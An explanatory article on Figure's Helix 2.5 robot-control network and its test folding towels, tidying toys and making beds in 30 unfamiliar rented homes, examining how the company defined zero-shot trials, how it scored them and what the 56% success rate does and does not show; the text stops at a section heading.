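# Figure's Helix 2.5 and its test on household chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

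## Figure, its humanoid robot and how such robots learn

Helix 2.5 is a neural network that controls Figure 03, a humanoid robot from the Californian company Figure. The company presented the network on 17 September 2026, after testing it in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Figure sent the robot in to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds "without any new training", as the company's founder, Brett Adcock (2026), wrote on X that day. The robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A version of the network that skipped the first stage of training, on video of people doing everyday work, completed 8%. Figure reported these results itself, and PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary for Korean developers of the company's post, repeats them.

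The homes were new to the robot, but it had had plenty of training before the test, including on all three chores in other places.

### The company and the robot

Adcock founded Figure in 2022 and runs it from San Jose. He had previously founded an online recruitment marketplace and the air-taxi maker Archer Aviation, and he hired engineers for Figure from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Investors including Nvidia and Qualcomm put more than $1 billion into the company in a round announced in September 2025, at a $39 billion valuation.

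Figure's first humanoid, Figure 01, appeared in 2023. The second worked at BMW's car factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it handled more than 90,000 components, according to Fox (2026) in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. Figure 03 followed in October 2025, with a design more suited to the home. By early November 2026 the company had built its thousandth unit and finished designing a Figure 04. It also had a newer model, trained on the same growing collection of human video, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*. Helix 2.5 is therefore no longer Figure's newest model, but it is the one that was tested in 30 homes.

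Figure 03 stands 173 cm tall and weighs 61 kg. Fox reports that it can carry 20 kg, operate for five hours and walk at up to 1.2 metres per second, an unhurried walking pace. For housework, its sensors matter more than its strength. According to Figure's launch post, its cameras have twice the frame rate of those on Figure 02, a quarter of the delay and a 60% wider field of view. Each palm also has a camera, which can keep the corner of a towel in sight when the hand closes on it and blocks the view from the head. Fingertip sensors detect forces as small as three grams, roughly the weight of a paperclip, which is sensitive enough to tell a firm grip from one that has begun to slip.

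The rest of the redesign concerns living with people. Foam covers the places where a finger could get caught, and washable textiles replace hard machined surfaces. The robot recharges by stepping onto a stand that feeds power through coils in its feet. A fast wireless link lets the whole fleet upload terabytes of recordings, which this kind of robot learns from.

### Teaching a robot to fold a towel

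To get a robot to fold a towel, an engineer could program each step by hand, telling it to find the corners, grip two of them, lift, and bring the edges together. Alternatively, people could show the robot what to do many times. Figure's February 2025 post *Helix*, which introduced the first version of its network, said that teaching a robot one new behaviour took either hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations.

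The demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. As the operator moves, the robot's arms and fingers follow, and a computer records the sensor readings at each instant along with the movement the operator commanded. A neural network then trains on many of these pairs until it can produce the movement from the sensor readings alone. The trained network is called a policy, and the method is called imitation learning.

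At each recorded moment, the sensor readings are *o*, the instruction is *l* and the operator's movement is *a*. The policy π computes a movement from *o* and *l*. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make the average gap between π(*o*, *l*) and *a* small over all recorded moments. A common choice is to minimise the squared gap, ‖π(*o*, *l*) − *a*‖². This measures how closely the policy matches the operator at each moment, but not whether the towel ends up folded, which is supposed to follow from matching the operator's movements.

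The instruction *l* distinguishes a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes images and worded instructions and outputs robot movements. With the same towel in view, "fold it" and "put it in the basket" should lead to different motions. Developers often build such a policy on a vision-language model, a network already trained on huge numbers of images and texts from the internet. The network therefore connects the word "towel" with the look of one before it is trained on any robot data.

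That is an example of pretraining, the first, broad stage of training, which uses data not chosen for the final task. Fine-tuning then trains the same network further on data for one task, here recordings of towels. The broad stage is meant to teach the network what all towels, tables and hands have in common, so that the narrow stage can be short. For Helix 2.5, Figure pretrained a base network on Index, the company's dataset of filmed human activity, then fine-tuned it separately for towels, toys and beds. This produced three policies, and PyTorchKR warns against reading the announcement as describing one fixed network that did every chore.

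### Why the next house is a problem

A policy that folds towels well in the room where operators recorded the demonstrations may fail next door, where the towel is thicker, the table is lower and more slippery, and the lamp is on the other side. A person would recognize the same chore, but the network receives images unlike the ones it trained on, and its output can be anything from nearly right to useless. Small errors also compound, because a slightly misplaced grip leaves the cloth in a shape that no operator ever produced, which makes the next movement a worse guess. The first Helix issued 200 movement commands a second, so a minute of folding took 12,000 commands, each of which could add to the error.

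A bed's height, the gap between the mattress and the wall, and the way a corner of the duvet hangs can each make a familiar movement fail, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次"空手闯进"30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. A bed against a wall may leave no room for the robot to walk round to the far side, which changes the order of the whole job.

Cloth is hard for a robot to handle even in a familiar room. A program can find a mug by its stored shape, but a comforter has "no fixed pose, no rigid geometry, no canonical grasp", according to Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* calls explicit object models brittle and unreliable for such material, and describes folding towels with a network that goes straight from images to motor control. Because this network has no stored model of a towel, it depends more on the variety of towels in its training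 data.

Much research on generalization, the ability to carry a skill over to new conditions, has used arms bolted to a table or robots on wheels that need open floor, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"*, a report on the announcement by the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技). A humanoid, by contrast, has to walk between the sofa and the coffee table, and every step changes what its cameras show and what its hands can reach. In a living room, it also has to free a hand halfway through a task or carry a bin while it picks things up.

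Other robotics researchers share Figure's view that this is the central difficulty. *π0.5* (2025), from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, ranks generalization above agility and dexterity as the biggest challenge in the field, because every home holds different objects in different places. *RDT2*, a 2026 paper on a robot model trained with more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations from a hand-held device, likewise notes that most systems work well only in the settings and on the hardware they trained with. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet GeekPark (极客公园), argues that this is also a commercial problem. Factories can make their workstations identical, but households will not rearrange their homes for a robot, and a robot whose maker must gather data and retrain it at each address is hardly a ready-to-deliver product.

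### From Helix to Helix 02

In the first Helix, from February 2025, Figure combined a slow model with a fast one to get both breadth and speed. Vision-language models can handle a wide range of scenes and wordings but run slowly, while policies fast enough to control fingers tend to be narrow. The slow model, System 2, was an openly available vision-language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Seven to nine times a second, it condensed the camera image, the robot's state and the spoken or written command into a single list of numbers. The fast model, System 1, had only 80 million parameters. It used the latest list and new images to issue movement commands for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second, or about 20 to 30 times for each update from System 2.

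Figure trained the two parts together on about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour. A separate vision-language model generated the instruction for each clip, giving the command that would have led to the behaviour shown. Because System 2 lags behind System 1 on the real robot, the engineers built the same lag into the training data so that System 1 learned to work from slightly outdated guidance.

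In that first post, Figure reported that the robot could pick up thousands of small household items it had never encountered when asked in plain language, but gave no success rate. The network controlled only the upper body. Figure also reported that one set of weights covered every behaviour without fine-tuning for any of them. Helix 2.5 is arguably a step back in this respect, since it needs a separately fine-tuned policy for each chore, though the chores are far longer than picking up a toy cactus.

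Helix 02 followed about a year later and extended control to the whole body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* explains that walking and handling objects are hard to separate, because lifting something shifts the robot's balance and stepping forward changes its reach. Older designs dealt with this by switching between separate controllers, so the robot walked, stopped, steadied itself, reached, and walked again. In Helix 02, System 1 sets targets for every joint, including the legs, and uses palm cameras and fingertip sensors as well as the head cameras.

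Beneath it is a new layer for balance and coordination, System 0, a network of 10 million parameters that turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this layer entirely in simulation. The network practised reproducing more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, converted to fit the robot's joints, in over 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. The engineers varied the simulated conditions widely, a technique called domain randomization, so that the real robot would be just one more variation. The finished layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure's robots had therefore already learned from human movement before Helix 2.5, but only how to stay upright and move smoothly, not what to do with household objects such as towels.

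In the main demonstration, the robot unloaded a dishwasher, put the dishes away across a full-sized kitchen, then reloaded the dishwasher and started it, all in four minutes without human intervention. The task took 61 actions, including shutting a drawer with its hip and raising the dishwasher door with a foot. Figure later demonstrated chores in other rooms. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* shows the robot wiping a surface, scooping up blocks and switching off a television. In the bedroom demonstration, two robots tidied up in less than two minutes, which included making a bed together. Figure stressed that each new job required new data but no new algorithm.

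Helix 02 learned its tasks from recordings made in the places where it would then perform them, as both PyTorchKR and 腾讯科技 report. The dishwasher video is therefore good evidence that the robot could work in that kitchen, but very little evidence that it could work in others. 极客公园 reports that the well-lit show-home setting was one of the most frequent complaints about earlier Helix demonstrations. Figure responded by testing Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes.

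### What Figure has disclosed about Helix 2.5

Figure has been fairly specific about how it trained Helix 2.5. Helix 02 started from an existing vision-language model, which had already learned from internet data. Helix 2.5 started from random weights, and Figure pretrained it only on Index, so everything the base network learned before fine-tuning came from recordings of human activity.

腾讯科技, which retells Figure's post at length, reports that the company kept the model's size constant while varying the amount of human video, but gives no parameter count. Its account also does not establish whether Helix 2.5 keeps the division into a slow, a fast and a balancing network. Because the new network does not start from a ready-made vision-language model, it is unclear how much language it can handle, and a policy that only folds towels could manage with very little. The first Helix ran entirely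 on two low-power graphics processors inside the robot. Without a parameter count for Helix 2.5, it is hard to judge from outside how much larger the network could grow before it no longer fits on board.

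## What "zero-shot" meant in the thirty-home test

Figure calls the robot's work in the 30 homes "zero-shot". In machine learning, the term usually means that a model handles something it saw no examples of in training. In this test, 腾讯科技 explains, the homes and the objects in them were new to the robot. A trial counted as zero-shot if Figure had collected no data in that home, if the toys, towels or bedding did not appear in the recordings used to fine-tune Helix for that chore, and if the network's weights did not change after the robot arrived. The definition did not require the chore to be new, and Figure had fine-tuned Helix for every chore in the test.

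Figure has also used "zero-shot" in other senses. In its post on the first Helix, the company applied the term only to unfamiliar objects. *Project Go-Big*, Figure's announcement about learning from human video, applied it to the kind of training data. In that work, robots navigated cluttered spaces after training only on egocentric video, which people film from their own viewpoint as they do a task. That is a stricter condition than in the Helix 2.5 test, where every policy had a second stage of training on the chore itself, though navigation is a simpler skill.

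"Zero-shot" describes the conditions of a trial, not its outcome, and Figure's robot failed 44% of its zero-shot trials. Nikolai Ensslen, a robotics entrepreneur quoted by 极客公园, uses "generalization" only for a system that works every time in a new place. By that definition, Helix 2.5 did not generalize. Most researchers treat generalization as a matter of degree, so they report success rates for it.

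### The robot had already learned the chores

Adcock wrote that the robots were doing tasks "without any new training", and readers can easily miss the word "new". IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) said that the robot had no extra training and began tidying on arrival. 东方财富网's *具身智能短板补齐？* (2026) used almost the same words. Both statements are correct if "extra" means training after the robot reached the home, but a reader could easily conclude that nobody had ever taught it to make a bed. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) went further, describing the robot as handling each new home almost "out of thin air".

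"Zero-shot" meant that the robots had received task-specific training elsewhere but none in the 30 homes, as Salvador (2026) explains in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. 极客公园 notes that the robot did not work out how to make a bed just from hearing a sentence. According to Fox, Figure used about half as much task-specific data as it had for a comparable Helix 02 policy.

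Figure also had experience teaching all three chores. It had reported that an earlier Helix learned to pull towels from a mixed pile, trace an edge with its thumb and pinch the corners before folding. Helix 02 had tidied a living room and helped make a bed. For the 30-home test, the company chose skills it already knew how to teach and tested whether they would work in unfamiliar homes.

### Four kinds of novelty

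A job can be unfamiliar to a robot in at least four ways: the home, the objects, their starting arrangement, or the task may be new. A new home or a new towel can disrupt a familiar movement, and a new arrangement changes which movement should come first. A new task changes the goal, so the robot needs to recognize a finished job and choose the steps that lead to it.

Figure's test covered new homes, objects and arrangements, but no new tasks. PyTorchKR lists what varied from trial to trial:

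| Chore | Home | Objects | Starting arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | Furniture, floors and lighting | Toys of different shapes and materials | Toys strewn over the floor, sofa and tables |
| Folding towels | Height and slipperiness of the work surface | Towels of different sizes and thicknesses | Towels put down at any angle, with any creases |
| Making the bed | Height and frame of the bed, free space around it | Bedding of different materials | Bedding pulled into disorder |

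New arrangements are probably the easiest of these challenges. Even in one room, no two heaps of towels are alike, so any set of demonstrations includes many arrangements. New homes are harder, and earlier versions of Helix had not been shown to work in them.

The towels in the test were new to the robot, but it had trained on other towels, so it was handling new objects from a familiar category. A new category would be a bigger step. For example, a policy that has only ever folded towels might have to fold a fitted sheet with elastic corners.

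The home, the objects and their arrangement were all new in every trial, so the overall success rate doesn't show which caused the most failures. Figure could have separated the effect of the home from that of the objects by testing the robot with towels from the task-specific data in new homes, then with new towels in a familiar room. If the policy did well in the first test but badly in the second, it would need training data with more varied towels rather than more varied homes.

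*RDT2* names new instructions and new robot arms, alongside new homes and objects, as things that make robots costly to adapt. Figure's test provides no evidence on the first two, because it used one type of robot and gave each policy a single job. 爱范儿's reviewer was disappointed to see only three tasks and wanted to see the robot wipe mirrors, sort food and cook. Those chores would have made the test broader, but they would not have been new tasks in the sense used here if Figure had fine-tuned a policy for each.

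### How Figure ran the test

爱范儿 reports that Figure picked out the toys, towels and bedding in advance and stored them separately. An AI model then checked whether any of them appeared in the task-specific data, and people reviewed the result. 爱范儿 and 腾讯科技 both describe this check, but neither explains how alike two objects had to be to count as the same. A white towel and a blue one from the same product line look different to a camera but fold the same way, so a lenient check would let in objects that are new only in appearance.

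The robot used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in each home, and Figure did not alter them for the test. Figure did choose the objects the robot picked up. According to PyTorchKR, the overlap check covered toys, towels and bedding but not furniture.

Before each trial, people scattered the toys, put the towels down without regard to direction or creases, and messed up the bedding. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in one of the company's videos, staff deliberately throw things around the room and a person hands the robot the basket to put them in. Robotics researchers call this preparation a reset. Many laboratories make it as exact as they can, for instance by marking positions on a table with tape, so that every policy is tested on the same problem. Figure left the details to chance and applied the same loose rules to every policy it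 compared.

The rules were the same for every policy, but the messes varied, so one policy may have got an easier heap of towels than its rival. Over 140 trials of each chore for each policy, this luck should mostly even out, but bias would not. If the person who scatters the toys knows which policy is about to run, they may unintentionally make the job slightly easier for the one they hope will win. A blind test guards against this by keeping that knowledge from the staff. Both 爱范儿 and 智东西 call Figure's test blind, but they do not specify who was unaware of what. Blinding the people who reset the room would matter as much as blinding those who judged the result.

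Figure also chose the software before the test. During training, engineers save many checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights at different moments, and some work better on a real robot than others. For each chore, Figure used the same checkpoint in all 30 homes. It did not adjust the weights for any home or object, or use recordings or results from the test to choose the checkpoint.

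Keeping one checkpoint throughout the test prevents a company from picking whichever one happened to do best in the test homes. Suppose a company has ten checkpoints that each succeed half the time, and tries each of them 20 times in those homes. By luck alone, the best of the ten will succeed in about 67% of its trials on average. Reporting that figure would overstate the robot's ability by 17 percentage points, even if the company falsified nothing. Keeping one checkpoint also means that the robot could not benefit in the thirtieth home from its mistakes in the first.

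### One base network, three policies

Fine-tuning gave the towel, toy and bed policies different weights, and only one policy controlled the robot in each trial. The trials therefore don't show whether the towel policy can still make a bed. Fine-tuning on one job often makes a network worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

With a single policy for all three chores, the robot would have to decide what to do with a towel lying on an unmade bed. It could fold the towel, move it out of the way or treat it as part of the bedding, depending on what the owner asked for. A separate towel policy avoids this decision because it only folds towels. Figure took the more general approach with the first Helix, whose single set of weights also handled drawers and refrigerators, tech360.tv reported.

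Because each chore has its own policy, someone, or some other program, must choose the right one before the robot starts. Figure must also collect data and fine-tune a policy for each additional chore, but it doesn't have to fine-tune again for each home. If that holds up, the amount of training will grow with the number of chores, not customers, which is a large improvement on Helix 02. Picking up toys and straightening a duvet require quite different movements, so a common base that helps with both has presumably learned something broader than either.

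### Three borderline cases

If the robot enters a new bedroom and finds a common bed model that also appears in the task-specific data, the trial still counts as zero-shot, because the home and bedding are new and the reported check did not cover bed frames. The robot still has to find its way around a strange room, but the mattress height and frame shape may be familiar. An antique bed with a high footboard would also count as zero-shot, but it would be a considerably harder test. Figure's 30 homes may have included both kinds of bed, and the overall success rate doesn't show how many there were of each.

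Folding a towel unlike any in the data would also count as zero-shot, but the evidence does not show that the robot can do it. The test towels varied in size and thickness, so there is good reason to expect the robot to manage another rectangular towel within that range. There is less reason to expect it to manage a baby's towel with a hood sewn into one corner, which does not fold neatly in half. The usual sequence of grips would leave the hood sticking out. Researchers call handling cases between the training examples interpolation, and going beyond them extrapolation. Both can be zero-shot, but neural networks are usually much better at interpolation.

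The test provides no evidence that the robot could load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar home. Helix 02 loaded one in Figure's demonstration, but that was a different network, trained on data from the same kitchen. None of the three policies tested in the 30 homes was for dishwashing. Figure would presumably have to gather dishwasher data, fine-tune a fourth policy and test it in unfamiliar kitchens. The results with towels and beds give some reason to think this would work, but plates break and racks leave little room for error.

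### How typical the homes were

Thirty homes is a large test for a humanoid robot, but a small sample for a claim about homes in general. All of them were in one metropolitan area, and Adcock describes them as rentals. A furnished home that a company can rent for a robot test is likely to be tidier and have less furniture than one where a family has lived for ten years. 腾讯科技 and 爱范儿 don't explain how Figure chose the homes, or whether it turned any down because of stairs, narrow passages or thick carpets. After watching the video, the reporter for 极客公园 still thought the homes looked like 30 well-lit show flats.

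爱范儿 raises a related objection. Rented homes vary in layout but may lack the full disorder of daily life, such as Lego bricks on the rug, a charging cable between the sofa cushions or a pile of toys across the robot's usual path. If owners have to clear these things away first, they are doing part of the robot's job. Figure's staff made a mess before every trial using objects the robot was there to handle, but real clutter also includes things it should leave alone, such as a half-finished jigsaw.

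In many countries people tuck in sheets and blankets instead of spreading a duvet, and some sleep on mattresses that they roll up in the morning. For a policy that has learned to pull up a duvet and set two pillows at the head of the bed, handling this bedding would be closer to a new task than to the same task in a new home.

The number of trials can also make the sample look larger than it is. With 140 trials of each chore, Figure ran four or five per home on average. Trials in the same bedroom share its bed, its lighting and its awkward corner, so their results tend to go together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by a design effect:

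1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of trials per home, and ρ measures how strongly results within a home resemble each other, from 0 (no more than results from different homes) to 1 (all trials in a home end the same way). With *m* at 4.7 and ρ at 0.2, the design effect is about 1.7, and 140 trials are equivalent to about 81 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to only 30. The value of 0.2 is illustrative, because the published totals do not show how much results differed between homes.

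Adcock and Figure's head of AI, Corey Lynch, stressed that the robot had at least one success in every home, according to 爱范儿. That standard is easy to meet because each home hosted about 14 trials on average across the three chores. If every trial had the same 56% chance of success, the robot would fail all 14 in a given home only about once in 100,000 times. A breakdown by home would be more useful, since it would show whether the robot was moderately reliable everywhere or excellent in some homes and poor in others.

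### Similar homes and objects in the pretraining videos

Figure's definition of zero-shot covers only the task-specific data for the chores, not Index, the much larger collection of human video on which Figure pretrained the base network. PyTorchKR and 爱范儿 say the company checked the test objects for overlap with the task-specific data, but neither mentions a similar check against Index.

The training data almost certainly resembled the test homes in some ways. Every 1,000 hours of Index contain 1,146 different objects and 116 different environments, 爱范儿 reports, and contributors come from 108 countries. Contributors probably did not film in any of the 30 rentals, but mass-produced towels, toys and beds look the same in thousands of homes. The base network may well have trained on video of someone folding the same model of towel that the robot later picked up.

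The three chores probably appear in Index too. According to 腾讯科技, none of them makes up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. Figure reasonably offers this as evidence that it did not build the dataset around the test. But 1.90% of a very large dataset is still a lot of video, since 100,000 hours of Index could include up to 1,900 hours of people making beds.

A customer wouldn't mind if the pretraining videos showed objects like those in the test homes. Pretraining on so much video is meant to leave as little as possible in a new home unfamiliar, so a robot that can handle an ordinary towel because it has learned from many similar ones is working as intended. But any such overlap matters for the claim that the robot had never seen these objects, which is established only for the task-specific data. Figure could settle the point by also running its overlap check against Index, then comparing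 the robot's success on objects with and without a close match in the videos.

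## How success was scored and how often the robot succeeded

A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. If it put 14 toys in the basket but left a fifteenth under the sofa, the trial was a failure, the same as if it had picked up none. The last column of the table shows the total of the time limits for the separate items.

| Chore | Complete when | Time limit | In total |
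|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | All 13 to 15 toys are in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 13 to 15 minutes |
| Folding towels | All four towels are folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 minutes |
| Making the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners are in the top third of the bed, and the duvet is flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 4 minutes |

The robot also failed if it ran out of time or if a person had to step in for safety, 极客公园 reports. Staff stopped the trial at the first such intervention. This rule depends partly on the supervisor's judgement, since a nervous supervisor will stop a robot leaning towards a lamp sooner than a relaxed one will.

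Figure also graded the quality of the work. According to PyTorchKR, the grade for a towel depended on the distance between its corners after folding, and the grade for a bed depended on whether the bedding lay in the top third and how well it lined up. PyTorchKR does not give the maximum distance between corners for a towel to count as folded. The top third of a two-metre mattress is 67 cm deep, so some of the beds that passed may have looked untidy.

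Many robotics studies give partial credit, for example by reporting the average share of steps the robot completed. Figure gave none in its headline results, so they are lower than they would be with partial credit. The strict rule is more informative for an owner in one respect, because someone has to check on a robot that usually leaves something undone.

### The results

Figure ran 420 trials with Helix 2.5 and another 420 with the version that had no pretraining on Index. PyTorchKR copied the counts from a chart in the company's post:

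| Chore | With Index pretraining | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying the living room | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Helix 2.5 did worst with toys, even though most of them keep their shape and cloth is supposed to be harder for robots to handle. This is probably because there were so many toys, and the robot could fail on each one.

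Press reports disagree about the success rate of the version without pretraining. Salvador and 智东西 give 9%, while IT之家 gives 8%. Both numbers come from Figure, which wrote 9% in the text of its post and 8% in the chart, as PyTorchKR points out. The chart matches the counts, since 35 successes out of 420 is 8.3%. The text may be based on a slightly different count, since 36 successes would be 8.6%, which rounds to 9%, but this is a guess.

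The discrepancy hardly matters unless someone compares the success rates as a ratio. 爱范儿 reports that pretraining raised the success rate by 522%, from 9% to 56%. Calculated from the counts, the increase is 577%. Dividing by a small number makes the result very sensitive to rounding, so the difference of 48 percentage points is a safer way to describe the improvement.

### How precise the 56% is

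If Figure repeated the test in 30 similar homes, luck alone would change the result a little. A simple estimate of the range, called a 95% confidence interval, is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of trials. For 237 successes in 420 trials, the margin is about 5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 52% to 61%. Each chore had only 140 trials, which widens the margin to about 8 points: 32% to 48% for toys, 54% to 70% for towels and 59% to 75% for beds. Helix 2.5 was therefore clearly worse at finishing the toys than at the other two chores, but its five-point advantage with beds over towels could easily be luck.

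These margins do not account for the correlation between trials in the same home (ρ). With an average of 14 trials per home and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 3.6, and the margin on the overall rate grows from 5 points to 9. The interval would then be 47% to 65%, too wide to conclude that the robot succeeds more often than it fails. With a ρ of 0.05, the margin is only 6 points. The true ρ may well be closer to this lower value when all three chores are pooled, because a low bed in one room is largely unrelated to a slippery table in another.

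极客公园 reports that Figure ran 140 trials of each chore, but not how it divided them among the 30 homes. Figure could have run 14 trials in every home, with five trials each of two chores and four of the third, and rotated the chore that got four. The same totals also fit a much less even split. A home without a good surface for folding might have hosted no towel trials, while another hosted ten. The homes with the most trials would then count the most in the 56% success rate, and if those homes were roomier, the rate would be too high for a typical home in the sample.

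### Reliability per toy and per towel

Success rates for chores of different lengths are hard to compare directly, so one option is to estimate how reliable the robot was with each item. If it has the same chance *q* of dealing with every item, and one item's outcome does not affect the next, its chance of finishing a chore with *k* items is *q*ᵏ. *q* is therefore the *k*th root of the success rate.

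For a room with 14 toys, the 14th root of 0.40 is about 0.94. For four towels, the fourth root of 0.62 is about 0.89. For a bed, if only the two pillows and two duvet corners matter, the fourth root of 0.67 is about 0.90. By this measure, the robot was better with individual toys than with towels or bedding, even though its success rate for the whole chore was lowest with toys.

By the same calculation, the 5% success rate with toys for the version without pretraining corresponds to about 81% per toy. Pretraining would then have cut the chance of missing a given toy from 19% to 6%, a big improvement but a less dramatic one than the rise from 5% to 40% of rooms. With towels, where the chores are shorter, the success rate per item would have risen more, from about 54% to 89%.

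Small differences in reliability add up over a long chore. The robot now succeeds with 94% of toys, missing one in 16. To clear a room of 14 toys nine times out of ten, it would have to succeed with more than 99%, missing about one in 130. At its present rate, it would have only a 14% chance of finding a place for every toy in a playroom with 30 on the floor.

Sunday Robotics, which is developing a rival household robot, reported that its ACT-2 system folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. 极客公园 says readers should not compare this directly with Figure's 62%. Each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them all in the basket. At 99.1% per garment, Sunday's robot would still fold four in a row about 96% of the time, so the length of the trials explains only a small part of the gap. The rest could come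 from differences in the robots, the fabrics, the rules for a good fold or the test locations.

All these estimates assume that the items were independent and equally difficult, which they surely were not. The counts are consistent with a much wider range. If the robot missed only one toy in each failed trial, it put away 96% of all toys. If it put away none in those trials, perhaps because a supervisor stopped it at the start, the share was 40%. For towels, the equivalent range is 62% to 91%. Counting the toys in the basket at the end of each trial would have been easy and would have given the actual share.

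The difficulty of the items matters as much as the average. A soft toy in the middle of the carpet is easy to pick up, but a thin plastic piece wedged against the skirting board may be nearly impossible for the robot to grasp. If most rooms had one such toy, the robot could have been almost perfect with the other 13 and still have failed in most rooms. Figure would then need to solve a few specific problems, such as reaching under furniture. If the robot instead dropped any toy now and then, Figure would need to make its grip steadier in general.

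If the results for each chore are independent, the chance that the robot tidies the living room, folds the towels and makes the bed on the same visit is 0.40 × 0.62 × 0.67, or about 17%. But homes probably differ in difficulty. All three chores may be easier in a spacious, well-lit home, so successes would tend to occur together and the real chance would be higher than 17%. It could not exceed 40%, because that is the robot's success rate for tidying the living room alone.

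### How fast the robot worked

The time limits were generous, so the success rate is a poor measure of speed. The best evidence of speed is the video Figure released. In one clip described by 智东西, the robot cleared a living room in about a minute and a half, including putting the basket in a corner. If that room contained a full set of 13 to 15 toys, the robot needed only six or seven seconds for each. That would be quick for a machine that walks at no more than 1.2 metres per second and has to bend down for most of the toys. The clip may show fewer toys or leave out some of the walking, so it is weak evidence of the robot's usual pace.

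Towels took much longer. The robot spread out and folded each one, stopping often to smooth the cloth, and needed more than five minutes for four. That is an average of about 75 seconds or more per towel, less than half the three minutes allowed. 智东西 found the folding precise but slow. A person could probably fold all four in about a minute, although speed may not matter to an owner who is out of the house.

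For the bed, the four-minute limit shows only that successful trials took no longer than four minutes. Figure's bedroom demonstration took less than two minutes, but it is not a fair comparison because it used two robots. They could stand on opposite sides of the bed and pull the duvet together, while a single robot has to walk round to reach the far corner.

Adcock posted four hours of video from the 30 homes, far more than companies usually release with a robot demonstration, but it can't include every success at normal speed. At five minutes each, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last more than seven hours. A list of completion times for all 237 successes would show the robot's speed better than any selection of clips, and would also show how many trials finished just within the time limit.

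### Recovering from mistakes

In the living-room clip, the robot's first grasp at the last object failed. It tried again from a different angle without stopping or waiting for help, 智东西 reports. Figure describes similar behaviour when the robot fails to pick something up or loses hold of the duvet. It may step back and change its stance, or walk round to the other side of the bed and continue, according to 腾讯科技.

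Some of this is to be expected from a policy that keeps computing new movements from new images. After a missed grasp, the toy is still on the floor and in view, so the policy's next output may simply be another reach. But if the robot is standing in the wrong place, it can repeat the same miss until time runs out. 极客公园 describes this as a typical weakness of vision-language-action models, which may keep repeating a learned movement without identifying why it failed. Stepping back before the second attempt is therefore more impressive than the second attempt itself, because the policy has to respond to a failed grasp by walking the robot out of a position that isn't working.

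If the robot gets two independent attempts at each toy, a grasp that works 75% of the time is enough to put away about 94% of toys, because both attempts fail only once in 16. With one attempt at each toy, the grasp would have to work 94% of the time, and a 75% grasp would clear a room of 14 toys in only about 2% of trials. The robot's grasp may therefore work well under 94% of the time, with repeated attempts making up the difference.

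Figure treats this ability to recover as an important effect of pretraining on Index, 腾讯科技 reports. But Helix could recover from some mistakes before Index. When the first Helix learned to fold laundry, it could already put back extra items after picking up more than one, and it untangled towels before folding them, according to Figure's post on that work. Recovery that involves the whole body in an unfamiliar room seems to be new. 智东西 and 腾讯科技 describe examples of it but give no numbers, so it is unclear whether the robot usually recovers from a failed grasp or only does so in the better clips. Comparing how often each of the two policies recovered would test Figure's explanation more directly than the overall success rates do.

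The 56% success rate and 44% failure rate already account for retries, because the robot could try again during the trials as long as it stayed within the time limit. This weakens 爱范儿's reason for viewing the 56% generously, which is that the robot can correct itself and try again, much as a child needs several attempts to learn to make a bed.

After a failure, the robot might sometimes succeed if it started the whole chore again. If chance alone decided each run, it would succeed at least once in two runs about 81% of the time. But if it failed because, say, the bed was too close to the wall, it would probably fail again. Figure ran several trials of each chore in most or all of the homes, so it should be able to tell from its records which of these is closer to the truth.

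### The 183 failures

Helix 2.5 failed in 84 trials with toys, 53 with towels and 46 with beds. 腾讯科技, 极客公园 and 爱范儿 do not report what went wrong. Under Figure's rules, a failed trial could mean that the robot left the job incomplete, ran out of time or needed a person to step in for safety. Having to stop a 61 kg robot before it falls onto the bed is a much bigger problem than finding a toy left behind the curtain, even if this happens rarely.

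Knowing the causes of the failures would also show what Figure has to improve. If most failures were timeouts, a faster robot might succeed in many of those cases without being any better at grasping. If many were safety interventions, the robot may have trouble balancing or moving through narrow spaces, and longer time limits would not help.

Unfamiliar homes may not have been the only difficulty. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 achieved about the same success rate in the 30 new homes as a Helix 02 policy did on its single familiar site, so Helix 02 also failed fairly often in a place it had trained for. Some of the 183 failures may therefore reflect how hard it is to finish a long chore without a lasting mistake, even in a familiar place. The comparison can't show how many, because the two networks differ in much more than where they worked. Running the Helix 2.5 policies in a room where Figure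 collected their training data, with the same rules and time limits, would give a much better estimate.

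## How the test compares with earlier robots in unfamiliar homes

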